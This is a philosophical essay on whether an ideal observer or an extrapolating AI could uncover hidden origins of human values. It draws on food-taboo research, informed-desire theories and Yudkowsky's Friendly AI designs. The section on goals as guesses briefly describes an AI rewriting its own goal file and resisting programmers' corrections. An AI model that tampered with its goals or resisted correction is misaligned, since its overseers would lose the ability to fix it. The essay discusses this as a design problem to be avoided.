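# Whether an Ideal Observer or an Extrapolating AI Could Discover Unknown Sources of Human Values

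## Hidden sources of value and the procedures meant to find them

Several theories in moral philosophy tie what is good for people, or what is right, to what people would want or approve of if they had all the relevant facts, made no mistakes in reasoning and had no bias. Since the early 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very capable AI could apply this idea by working out what people would want if they knew more, and acting on that. Some of what people don't know is about themselves. Natural selection, upbringing, culture and the workings of each person's mind all helped to form human values, and nobody has more than a partial account of how. Could a method for improving on our present values also discover where those values came from, and would it have to in order to get the right answer?

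*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) concludes from a range of experiments that ordinary people often misidentify the causes of their own moral judgements. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. One extreme case they describe is a patient whose brain hemispheres no longer communicated. Experimenters showed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere only, and he got up and walked away. When they asked him why, he answered with his left hemisphere, which had no access to the command, that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

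### Outputs, processes and a forbidden root

A *value-determining process* is any process, whether evolutionary, developmental, cultural or psychological, that causes people to hold the values they do. Its *outputs* are the judgements, statements and choices it produces, such as calling an act cruel, voting or refusing a food. A *hidden process* is a value-determining process that is unknown or known only to specialists. Anyone can record outputs, but identifying the process behind them takes inference, and more than one process can produce the same outputs.

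Suppose the people of a village condemn eating a certain root. The root is toxic, but it acts slowly enough that a rival village still eats it. Both facts have held for as long as anyone can remember, and nobody knows which of them sustains the taboo. Parents may still warn their children because root-eaters often fell ill, or villagers may avoid the root because they don't want to resemble their rivals. Every recorded scolding and refusal fits both explanations, which lead to different predictions only if conditions change, such as when a harmless variety of the root appears. If the toxicity sustains the taboo, the villagers should eventually accept eating the harmless variety, but if the rivalry does, they should keep forbidding it for as long as their rivals eat it.

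Real food taboos are messier, but the same two explanations turn up constantly. In *Food taboos*, Meyer-Rochow (2009) examined dietary rules from Malaysia, Papua New Guinea and Nigeria and from Hindu and Jewish tradition. He found some that protect health, some that share out scarce resources and some that mostly reserve good food for powerful men, and he doubted that any single theory covers them all. He also argued that any taboo a group acknowledges as its own helps to hold the group together, whatever else it does. If so, the explanations are hard to tell apart, because group identity will be present in every case, including those where it doesn't explain why the taboo exists.

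Asking people does not settle the matter either, because the reasons they give are outputs too. Arzoaquoi, Essuman and colleagues (2015), in *Motivations for food prohibitions during pregnancy and their enforcement mechanisms*, gathered the views of 155 people in a rural district of Ghana, where pregnant women may not eat snails. One elderly man cited both identity and health. He said that his people, the Krobo, dislike snails, that strangers may not bring them into Krobo homes, and that snails harm those who eat them and the baby in the womb. Arzoaquoi and colleagues judged that social and cultural concerns motivate the district's pregnancy taboos more than health does, but this is a finding about the reasons people give.

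An investigator also cannot assume that the health reasons given for a taboo hide some other motive. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* summarises work by Henrich and Henrich reporting that Fijian taboos for pregnant and nursing women selectively prohibit the most toxic marine species. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* says these taboos reduce the chance of fish poisoning during pregnancy by 30%, but adds that pregnancy taboos in many other places keep women from nutritious food and can leave them malnourished. A health rationale alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a taboo protects people or harms them.

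### What counts as a source

People who ask for the source of a value may want different things. They may want a past cause, such as natural selection or an outbreak of poisoning four generations ago. They may want a mechanism at work now, such as an emotion like disgust or a learning rule like a child's tendency to copy whoever the other children admire. Or they may want the principle that the person who holds the value would endorse on reflection, and that would justify the value if anything does. For the villagers, this might be the principle that a community should forbid only what does harm.

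The Ghanaian study gives a good example of how a taboo's past cause can differ from its present mechanism. Pregnant women in the district are forbidden to eat rat. A 46-year-old man traced the avoidance of rat to ancestors who settled on rocky ground, could not dig graves, and laid their dead in caves, where rats dug out the bones. Whether or not this history is accurate, it was not the reason a 32-year-old woman gave for keeping the food taboos. She said that only by keeping them would she deliver safely. Someone could know every fact about the caves and still not know what goes on in her mind when she turns down a meal.

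Biologists have long drawn a similar distinction. Ernst Mayr separated ultimate causes, which are evolutionary explanations such as natural selection, from proximate causes, which are immediate ones such as physiology. He held that the two answer different questions and so do not compete. Niko Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour cover mechanism, development, survival value and evolutionary history. *Mayr and Tinbergen* (2020) calls it a misconception that Mayr's two categories map neatly onto Tinbergen's four questions. Development is an obvious difficulty when the distinction is applied to human values. A strict upbringing that ended thirty years ago is a past cause of an adult's values but not an evolutionary one, and the guilt it left is a mechanism that still operates.

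An endorsed standard differs from both because it need not have caused anything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more. A man called Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI able to inspect the history of Fred's mind finds that Fred hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and it predicts that this hope will deepen over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that Steve's death is not part of what Fred really wants, in the sense that should guide a helper.

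Fred's hatred is a mechanism that was hidden from him. Discovering it gives him a reason to change course only because of the standard he already professed. If he had considered hatred a perfectly good reason to kill, he would have carried on. Only past causes and present mechanisms are value-determining processes in the strict sense, though a standard becomes one when people start to shape their conduct by it.

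Writers on the subject often conflate these meanings. In one sentence, Muehlhauser and Helm regret that our values are products of evolutionary and cultural accident, that they are influenced by factors we wish were irrelevant, and that we cannot access them through introspection. The first complaint is about past causes, the second requires a standard of relevance, and the third is about present mechanisms.

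### Who knows already

Whether a process counts as hidden depends on what "common knowledge" means, and philosophers use the phrase more strictly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late. This fact is *mutual knowledge*, even if each student thinks she alone knows it. It becomes *common knowledge* once somebody says it aloud, because each student then knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

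A process can therefore fall short of common knowledge in different ways. Perhaps nobody knows what sustains the root taboo. Or an anthropologist may have worked it out and published the answer, but no villager has read it. Or every villager may know that the taboo is about the people over the hill, but believe that the others sincerely worry about poison.

How much there is to discover depends on who already has the answer. If the anthropologist has it, a procedure only needs to find the right article and judge whether to believe it, and the judging is probably harder. If nobody has it, the procedure must do new science, which is the only case of discovery in the full sense. If every villager privately has it, there is nothing left to find out about the taboo, but the villagers don't know that the others have the answer too.

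That kind of knowledge can still change what people do, as an old puzzle retold in the encyclopedia shows. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each diner can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both messy diners could already see a messy face, but the announcement lets each reason that if her own face were clean, the other would see only clean faces, realise that the cook meant her, and wipe at the first ring. When nobody moves at the first ring, each concludes that her own face is messy, and both wipe at the second. With *k* messy diners, the same reasoning takes *k* rings. A taboo that everyone privately sees through might likewise end after one candid village meeting, without anybody learning anything new about roots.

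### A judge who knows and a method that must find out

An *ideal observer* is an imagined judge who knows all the facts and has no bias. Ideal observer theories hold that this judge's reactions determine what is right or good. Philosophers have read Adam Smith and David Hume this way, and Roderick Firth and Richard Brandt developed the best-known modern versions in the 1950s. In the usual version, the observer's approval makes an act right, rather than revealing that it was already right. Similarly, a *full-information account* says that a person's good is what they would want, or would want for their actual self, if they were rational and knew all the facts.

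An *extrapolation procedure* starts from actual people and computes what they would value under stated improvements, such as knowing more. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on a site largely about AI alignment, begins with a friend who asks for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator and bring that, because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see what you see. Besides adding knowledge, the article considers extrapolating people by having them consider more arguments, or by giving them better self-knowledge and perhaps more self-control. Its example of self-knowledge is someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes they are acting out of goodness of heart, but who would drop the campaign if they saw a printout of their own emotions that showed all their bitterness.

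pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, in *Value Extrapolation*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, go further and put full information about the origins of our motivations among the ideal conditions. They also hold that those origins lie outside conscious reach. By "origins" they seem to mean the historical path to our current values at one moment and the unconscious processes behind them at another, and the two would take quite different research to uncover.

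The ideal observer has all this information by definition. Whether poison or rivalry sustains the taboo is a matter of fact, and the observer knows all the facts, so the theory doesn't have to explain how the observer learned this one. An extrapolation procedure has to be supplied with its information. Yudkowsky's design needs knowledge of the person, which could be a complete readout of the brain or an approximate model of the mind, and it also uses whatever the AI knows about the rest of the world. In the lemonade case, the helper has already looked in the refrigerator. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, and the helper knows that the diamond is in box B. When nobody knows that a process exists, nobody has yet made the equivalent observation.

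Two separate claims need testing here, though people who like the general idea of extrapolation can easily accept both without distinguishing them. The first is that an extrapolation procedure could find the hidden processes that generate values. Yudkowsky plainly hoped for something like this in his own case, writing of possible "light within me that I do not realize", which he would accept if somebody pointed it out to him. The second is that a good extrapolation must be based on those processes and not only on their outputs. An AI might learn exactly why the village shuns the root, then find that the villagers' considered verdict is the same whether or not that reason is taken into account. The discovery would then be possible but unnecessary. If it were necessary but impossible, the whole programme would be in a much worse position, since a sound extrapolation would need knowledge that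 no procedure could get.

Muehlhauser and Helm retell a story that suggests outputs are not enough. In it, the army trained a neural network to pick out tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well even on photographs held back from its training but failed on a fresh batch, because the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. The story may well be a legend, but this kind of failure does happen. A system that learned only from the villagers' verdicts might have learned "condemn what is toxic" or "condemn what the rivals eat", and its makers could not tell from the verdicts which rule it had learned.

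However, some kinds of source may not matter. Arbital equates what is right, for a given person, with the result of extrapolating that person's mind as it is now. The article compares this with counting apples. A different history might have led human brains to compute something other than number, but it would not have changed how many apples are on the table. On this view, the mind's current mechanisms are indispensable because the procedure extrapolates them, while the distant past matters only as evidence about them.

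The past causes of a desire still matter by some people's standards. Muehlhauser and Helm describe the values worth having as partly those we would hold if our desires had been shaped by the processes we want to shape them. Someone who accepts this cannot evaluate a desire without knowing its history. Similarly, a villager who thinks that taboos born of spite deserve no respect has to find out whether a particular taboo began that way.

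## What an ideal observer is supposed to know

A villager who wants to know whether spite lies behind the root taboo thinks the history of her values matters, but philosophers who tie a person's good to informed desire don't always count that history as part of being informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who identified the good with what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of what getting it would be like. Because a forecast covers only the future, the villager could have a perfect one for eating the root, including the taste and the stomach ache, and still not know why her grandmother forbade it. Some later theories widened the information enough to include the grandmother's reasons, but they differ on what this knowledge is supposed to do.

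### An observer who knows everything

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, required the observer to know the most. On his analysis, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. A summary hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the observer's properties. He knows every non-moral fact and is *omnipercipient*, meaning he can picture all of those facts vividly at once. He has no personal stake in the case, has no passions about the people in it, and is consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left out moral facts because a definition of rightness would be circular if it relied on a judge who already knew what was right.

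The ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, including those about hidden processes, but it is less clear how he uses this knowledge. Firth prevents bias by removing the observer's interests and passions, not by having him trace their causes, so hatred like Fred's cannot distort his judgement. He still has the dispositions that normal people share. If natural selection has given every normal person a revulsion at something harmless, the observer presumably feels it too. He knows why he feels it, but no property on Firth's list would make him discount it.

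### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described something closer to a procedure. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Knowing the facts is not enough. Adrian Piper, who criticises Brandt at length, gives an example in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. A 20-year-old knows that at 60 she will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but 60 is too far away to worry her much. The therapy would have to make that fact vivid enough to extinguish her desire to start smoking.

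The therapy can also use facts about how a desire arose. Suppose a student dreads becoming a plumber, and would dread it even if the pay were excellent. She starts by collecting facts that might bear on the dread, such as what plumbers do all day, how they like it, and how she came to feel this way. She finds that her parents sneered whenever manual work came up, and that she has never watched a plumber at work. She then repeatedly pictures all this in detail, including when she is considering an apprenticeship. Nobody may praise her, scold her or use their authority to sway her, because Brandt wants only the facts to change her attitude. The dread was irrational in his sense if it fades, and rational if it would persist however often she repeated the exercise.

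Brandt expected this to work because he thought people acquire many of their desires by conditioning. The student learned to associate plumbing with her parents' scorn. Each time she thinks about plumbing and no scorn follows, the association should weaken, and knowing that the scorn came from her parents, not from plumbing itself, should help. Brandt expected the therapy to weaken other aversions like hers, which people pick up from others without experiencing the thing itself. He also expected it to weaken desires that rest on false beliefs, desires that generalise from an untypical case, such as a fear of all dogs after one bite, and desires made stronger by early deprivation, as when someone starved of affection in childhood can never get enough of it.

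In these cases the origin of a desire is useful information, but for Brandt it doesn't by itself determine whether the desire is rational. The person who got too little affection may understand why he craves it and still crave it just as much. If so, his craving is rational by Brandt's definition.

Brandt worried that people could conceivably decondition themselves out of almost anything they had learned to like, including Christmas carols and their own mothers, so a test based on what could be removed would condemn far too many desires. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Piper objects that "would" is no different from "could" here, because what would happen in a therapy that nobody has undergone is itself only conceivable. That seems hasty, since a rope that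 nobody has loaded would still snap under some weights and hold under others. But without carrying out the therapy, nobody can easily tell which desires it would remove.

Brandt also limited the information the patient considers to what the science of the day accepts and what public evidence supports (Velleman, 1988, *Brandt's Definition of Good*). The origin of the root taboo therefore belongs in the villagers' therapy if an anthropologist has published it, even if none of them has heard of her, but not if nobody has worked it out. The villagers' aversion to the root could then be rational this year and irrational in ten years because somebody had published an article, with no change in the villagers.

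### Railton's informed adviser

Railton (1986) drops this limit in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his body and mind, his circumstances and, explicitly, his history. Railton calls the result A+. Roughly, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, A+ already has full information and wants no more for himself, but he may well want A to want some.

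Murphy (1999) notes the same contrast between Brandt, who requires only "established facts", and Railton, who requires full information. Neither kind of account explains how to discover hidden processes, because Brandt has something like a method but leaves out processes that nobody has found, and Firth and Railton include those processes without offering a method for finding them.

Even where Railton includes a desire's history in what the observer knows, it often makes little difference to the advice. In his main example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often cannot detect by introspection, and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Lonnie-Plus also knows that Lonnie craves milk because he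 is homesick and milk is familiar. But if the craving had come from an advertisement, the advice would be the same, because it depends on the state of Lonnie's body and what each drink would do to it.

Lonnie can even arrive at the right desire without knowing any of this. He drinks the milk, feels worse, happens to buy some 7-Up and feels much better by morning. After enough such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. Railton calls this learning the *wants/interests mechanism* and admits it is unreliable. People may never have the experiences that would correct them. Culture lets them learn over many lifetimes, but it can also instil wants that conflict with their interests. Humans also evolved mostly in conditions unlike today's, so what motivates people may differ from what would please them most.

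Causes matter more in explaining wants like these, which trial and error has not corrected. Railton mentions sugar, which people took to much faster than to other equally cheap foods once factories could mass-produce it. Their liking for the taste doesn't fully explain this. We also need to know what sugar does to us and how production and demand grew together.

Railton thinks that facts about A and his circumstances, which he calls the *reduction basis*, make things good for A. A+'s wants do not, even though A+ is the best-known part of the theory. He compares the case with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed judge would assign the correct probability to an atom's decay because of the physics, which doesn't depend on the judge. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the theory can achieve all its goals, focusing on things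 that are in a person's interest for their own sake. But if Railton is right about the reduction basis, an investigator could in principle study those facts directly, without consulting an imaginary adviser.

Other versions give origins a smaller or less direct role. Lewis (1989), like some other philosophers, analyses value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude under suitable conditions. For Lewis, the attitude is wanting to want something, and the main condition is imagining it fully. Sobel points out that Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every truth. A desire's origin would then matter only to someone who needed to know it to imagine the option properly.

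In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith also requires a fully rational person to bring their desires into a coherent whole. Discovering a desire's origin can therefore matter in another way, by showing that the desire doesn't fit with the rest. A villager might learn that her disgust at the root came from rivalry, notice that she gives rivalry no weight anywhere else in her life, and drop the disgust.

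### Whether anyone could be so well informed

Velleman objects to Brandt's demand for vividness. People can represent the same facts in words, in pictures or as a story, and may respond differently to each, so "ideally vivid" does not pick out a single therapy. This objection seems to apply especially to facts about origins. One accurate account of the taboo's history might present it as loyalty to the villagers' own people and another as spite towards the people over the hill. The best reply is probably to insist on accuracy and accept that several accurate accounts may lead to different answers. Railton already allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would make A's good plural but still defined.

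Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. His example is an adviser who has to know what each of someone's possible first kisses would be like. After a few of them, she can no longer experience another as a first kiss. Wiping her memory each time would restore the novelty, but she would eventually have to remember all the kisses to compare them.

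Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a similar difficulty about whole lives. People imagine a single viewpoint that shows how every possible life would look to the person living it. But the appeal of a life of unquestioning faith may depend on traits that a life of restless doubt would destroy. One person probably could not have both sets of traits and appreciate both lives.

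A defender can reply that few real decisions require anyone to rank every possible life, and that no single mind has to contain Railton's reduction basis. That seems right, but it gives up the idea of a single adviser who has seen everything, which was much of the theory's appeal. By 2009 Sobel was less critical. He still took the difficulty seriously but called informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends a version of them.

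Even a coherent adviser might care about very different things from the person they advise. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that people like to think their good depends on something in themselves, since otherwise it is unclear why they should take an interest in it. Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge someone's life must not be completely alien to their own. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, reports that Rosati also starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If full information turned Lonnie into someone with quite different concerns, it is not obvious why the original Lonnie should listen to him.

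Sobel replies that we don't normally feel alienated from something good merely because we didn't know we would like it. Butter pecan ice cream suits someone who would love it, even if she has never tried it. Similarly, it would be strange for a traveller to refuse to ask locals about restaurants for fear that the answer might give him desires that aren't his own.

This works well for ice cream but less well for information about one's own attachments. A woman who could see every cause of her affection for her brother might feel it less, but it would be odd to conclude that the affection had never been part of her good. Railton recognizes the more general problem that giving people information may disturb the psychology one set out to measure, much as asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. His use of A+ as an adviser partly solves this problem, since A+ could have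 lost her affection for the brother and still want A to stay fond of him. Railton admits, however, that A+ may be psychologically unable to set her own feelings aside.

### Why informed desires should count at all

In his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires make things good should prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have. As Sobel presents the argument, Enoch compares correcting desires to maintaining a watch. We charge the battery and clean the mechanism because there is a correct time independent of what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, Enoch thinks correcting people's desires makes sense only if the desires track some value that is independent of them, and philosophers who ground value in desire deny that any such value exists.

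Enoch does not accept that more plausible verdicts justify the appeal to informed desires, since a philosopher could build many theories that give the same verdicts. He also considers an argument from Lewis that idealising only extends what people already do, which is to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure about it. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes that his objection may not apply to philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary idea of value, as several of his targets did.

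Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something is not, in a sense, a desire for that thing as it really is. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester has them cleanse their palate between samples, keeps them equally hungry for each one and varies the order. These precautions make sure that the person is responding to the ice cream and not to a trace of toothpaste, and the tester can take them without any prior view about which flavour the person ought to prefer. Enoch was not satisfied with this reply and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

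Sobel's defence seems strong, but it gives little reason to investigate the origins of values. It justifies telling people what an option would be like, which usually doesn't include where their desire for it came from. A villager can know just what eating the root would be like without knowing any village history. Enoch's watch example is a better argument for investigating origins, because learning how an instrument works helps us find out when it goes wrong. Debunking arguments rely on much the same idea. But anyone who uses the example this way has to believe that there is something for the instrument to measure correctly, which the philosophers Enoch criticises deny.

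They can still treat origins as relevant when people's own desires refer to them, as with the villager who won't respect any taboo that arose from spite. Sobel also mentions a broader justification, that a person is more rational the more truths inform their desires, which would include truths about origins. He sets it aside because most of these philosophers probably didn't have it in mind, since Lewis asked only for accurate imagination and Bernard Williams only for the absence of false beliefs.

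### Approximating an informed judge

None of these philosophers set out to write a research method. But if a finite procedure is to stand in for the informed judge, somebody needs a way to tell whether it is getting closer to the judge's opinions. A familiar complaint against the theories is that these opinions are hard to discover. Sobel counts this in their favour, arguing that nobody who wanted to rig a theory to give convenient answers would choose such a judge.

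In a footnote, Railton suggests that an investigator might extrapolate to A+ one fact at a time, since a large change in belief could consist of many small ones. We can be fairly confident about the effects of small changes. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Railton calls it a "big 'if'" whether the order of the facts matters.

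Let *D* be a person's desires, *f*(*D*) the desires they would have after learning one fact, and *g*(*D*) the desires they would have after learning another. The order of learning makes no difference if *g*(*f*(*D*)) = *f*(*g*(*D*)) for every pair of facts, whatever the person has already learned. This condition might easily fail. A villager who hears about the rivalry first may laugh at the taboo and ignore the toxicology, while another who hears about the poison first may still think the taboo sensible after learning about the rivalry. Ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 orders. An investigator could try only a few of these, and would need different people for each because people can't unlearn a fact at will, so she might discover that the order matters but could not show that it never does.

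Railton's alternative is a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, which would make A+ unnecessary. Similarly, *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, suggests looking for the causes that change people's desires as they learn more, such as fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy, and for the human features that make us respond to them. If we had a good enough theory of these causes, we could consult it instead of imagining informed advisers. The main task would then be to discover the processes that determine values. But the theory would need testing on people who had actually become better informed, and nobody can yet observe how people respond to an origin that remains undiscovered.

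According to Arbital, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI ran an approximation of the extrapolation on a good model of your mind, and told you that after some thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right. The article accepts that we cannot run the full process ourselves. A lot then depends on whether the AI is trustworthy, because the listener has no completed extrapolation to compare its answer with. A change of mind isn't proof of progress either. The article warns that the things that can change someone's mind may include patterns of rotating spirals that in effect hack the brain.

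If an investigator instead kept adding facts until the verdict stopped changing, she would show only that the verdict is stable under the facts she has tried. The villagers might keep their opinion of the root after learning fifty facts about nutrition, then change it after learning one more about their rivals.

A better test would be to withhold the published explanation of a taboo from the procedure and see whether it finds the explanation. Investigators could then tell the people who keep the taboo, and check whether the procedure correctly predicted their reaction. Success in many such cases would be evidence that the procedure can find hidden origins and predict how people would react to learning them. It would be weaker evidence about origins that nobody has found, since specialists may have missed those because they left fewer traces.

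## Designs that look for sources of value their makers do not know

An AI that looked for unknown sources of value would need a reason to look and a way to tell when it had found one. Yudkowsky tried to supply both in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long, unimplemented design for an AI that could rewrite its own code while staying benevolent, or "Friendly". He assumed the programmers would get some of the moral content wrong, and he wanted the AI to correct their mistakes by working out why they had said what they said, even when they didn't know themselves.

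### Goals as guesses

Suppose the programmers describe Friendliness as fulfilling people's requests without overriding their wishes. If the AI aims at whatever its own file on Friendliness contains, it can succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. If it aims at the description itself, it has no reason to tamper with the file, but it will also resist the programmers when they try to improve the description. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to treat Friendliness as something outside itself, and the description as only the best current account of it. He called this *external reference semantics*. The programmers' statements are then evidence about the goal, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the weather.

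He illustrates this with an AI that assigns a 90% probability to an action being Friendly and waits for a programmer's reaction. The table divides 100,000 possible worlds by whether the action is Friendly and how the programmer responds.

| | Programmer calls it Friendly | Programmer calls it unFriendly | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

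If the programmer approves, 72,100 worlds remain, and the action is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the AI's confidence rises from 90% to 99.86%. If she objects, the probability that the action is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. If she says nothing, the AI's confidence rises a little, to 95.24%, because this programmer comments more often on bad actions than on good ones.

Uncertainty about the goal also gives the AI a reason, at least in principle, to learn more about it. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. This reduction applies equally to most plans, so it changes few decisions. But a plan that would cut the AI off from further evidence looks worse, because a better-informed AI could later get the remaining 10% right. The AI can work this out without any idea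 of what the description is missing.

### Vehicle 4,145

An AI that treats its programmers as informants will eventually have to work out how they know what they know. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a morally neutral example, a traffic-control AI whose programmers want every vehicle in a city to reach its destination at 40 miles per hour, but give the instruction separately for each vehicle. After some 4,000 instructions, a falling refrigerator hits all the programmers, and the AI has to decide for itself what to do with vehicle 4,145.

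The AI could arrive at 40 in several ways. It could assume that the goal stays the same over time, so that a good prediction of what the programmers were about to say is also a good guess about what the goal already is. It could look for the shortest description that covers all the instructions so far, and "every vehicle at 40" is far shorter than 4,000 separate facts. Or it could study the programmers. A brain scan might show that a general rule about vehicles produced all the individual instructions, and that rule would then be evidence about the goal.

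Only the brain scan is used to look for a process, since the shortest description just summarises outputs. The two methods give the same answer here, but they could differ in other cases. Suppose the rule in the programmers' heads was "as fast as is safe", and every road so far had been dry. An AI that relied on the shortest description would still send vehicles out at 40 in the first snowfall.

Even a weak expectation can affect what the AI does. If it gives a 10% chance to the goal being stable and a 10% chance to the programmers saying "40", that is enough for a 1% chance that vehicle 4,145 should go at 40. If no other consideration opposes this, the AI moves the vehicle, though at a hundredth of the usual priority. If a programmer then said, with a stated confidence of 0.001%, that the vehicle should go at 39, the AI would still consider 40 more likely. Yudkowsky calls this a tiny amount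 of independence from the programmers, but without it the AI could never correct them.

Someone who feared a disobedient AI might prefer to define the goal as "what the programmers say". That definition leaves the AI no unknown sources of value to search for. There is no fact about what the goal requires for vehicle 4,145 until a programmer states it, and her earlier thoughts have no bearing on it. The AI could scan her brain and find the general rule, but the rule would not be evidence of what the goal already was. The AI could still use the rule to predict her next statement, and might even move the vehicle into position ahead of time, but it could never conclude that she had misspoken.

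The same would be true in the village with the forbidden root. An AI that defined wrongness as whatever the villagers condemn might discover that rivalry sustains the taboo, and use this to predict their scoldings better. It would have no other use for the discovery, because by its definition the villagers cannot be mistaken about what is wrong.

### Shapers

Yudkowsky used the term *shaper* for anything that produces the content of someone's moral outlook or modifies another shaper. He imagines someone proposing that a Friendly AI should give only half weight to requests from people whose surnames start with P. Most of us would reject this at once and, if pressed, might say that all people are morally equal. He traces that belief to a tendency, common to all humans, to expect special treatment to rest on some special feature of the person, and he traces that tendency to our habit of expecting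 everything to have a cause. Even the proposer relies on the shared tendency when she replies that people with P surnames are responsible for 90% of all mime performances.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have this whole network as well as the verdicts it produces, so that it could predict the programmers' answers to new questions and correct their mistakes. Shapers can also count for or against each other. For example, some moral ideas spread because they appeal to hatred and fear, and Yudkowsky expects most people who notice this to try to compensate for it. He thinks they would object even more strongly to a moral view that depended on a false factual belief.

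This lets the AI correct people's moral judgements. Suppose a programmer makes a moral statement, and the AI works out that it came from a shaper combined with a factual error. The AI keeps the shaper, replaces the error with the correct fact, and derives a new judgement from the two.

Suppose a village elder condemns eating a new, harmless variety of a root. The AI traces his verdict to a concern for people's health and a mistaken belief that the new variety is as toxic as the old one. It keeps the concern, corrects the belief and concludes that people may eat the new root. This conclusion depends on the AI having found the right shaper, which here is the concern behind the verdict. If the elder instead objects because the village's rivals eat the new root, and they do eat it, he has made no factual error and his verdict stands, unless some other shaper counts against rivalry. The AI has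 to infer both the shaper and the belief from the verdict, and more than one pair will usually fit.

### Anchors

An AI with shapers could catch errors that programmers make openly, such as claiming that one principle follows from another when it doesn't. The correction from A to E is harder, because the programmer may never have mentioned B or C. Yudkowsky added *anchors* for such cases, so that the AI could discover and absorb moral content that its programmers were unaware of. An anchor is a piece of the AI's current moral content whose causes are not fully known. A programmer creates one by saying that something seems like a good or bad idea and that she may not know all her reasons.

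The anchor refers to whatever was going on in the programmer's mind when she said it. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI can trace this by asking her probing questions, or by inferring the causes from known facts about humans, using probability theory and a preference for simple explanations. A superintelligent AI could in theory scan her brain without harming her and find all the cognitive causes of her belief. He mentions the scan mainly to show that an anchor refers to a physical fact. Whatever the AI finds has the same weight as if the programmer had stated it directly.

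Anchors for bad ideas are especially useful when an argument fails. Suppose the elder tells the AI never to serve the old root because it brings bad luck, but adds that he isn't sure this is the only reason. The AI can easily refute the argument about luck, and without an anchor it would have no reason left to avoid the root and might start serving it. An anchor makes it assign some probability to a valid reason that the elder only dimly grasps, and look for that reason. If his grandparents had seen people fall ill from eating the root, the anchor might save lives.

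An AI told to look for a reason may find one that nobody ever had. Yudkowsky saw this risk, particularly with anchors for good ideas, and insisted that an anchor refer to causes that were really at work in the human mind. He also warned programmers against marking everything they cared about as an anchor, because the AI would correctly infer that they had done so out of nervousness. Any evidence that the nervousness was misplaced would then discredit all the markings at once.

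Each way of tracing an anchor has its own weakness when nobody knows the answer. Questions reveal only what people can report, which is often not the real cause. Inference depends on known facts about humans, which may fit several explanations equally well. A brain scan is much better at revealing mechanisms that operate now than causes in the past. A scan of the elder might show disgust whenever someone mentions the people over the hill. But if the taboo began with an outbreak of poisoning that no one remembers, the scan won't reveal the outbreak.

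Something must also prompt the search. An anchor is easy to place when someone feels unsure of their reasons, but people can be confident and wrong, like the split-brain patient who said he wanted a drink. Yudkowsky allows the AI to suspect on its own that something deserves an anchor. That helps, but the AI would then need its own grounds for suspicion, because a confident person gives it none.

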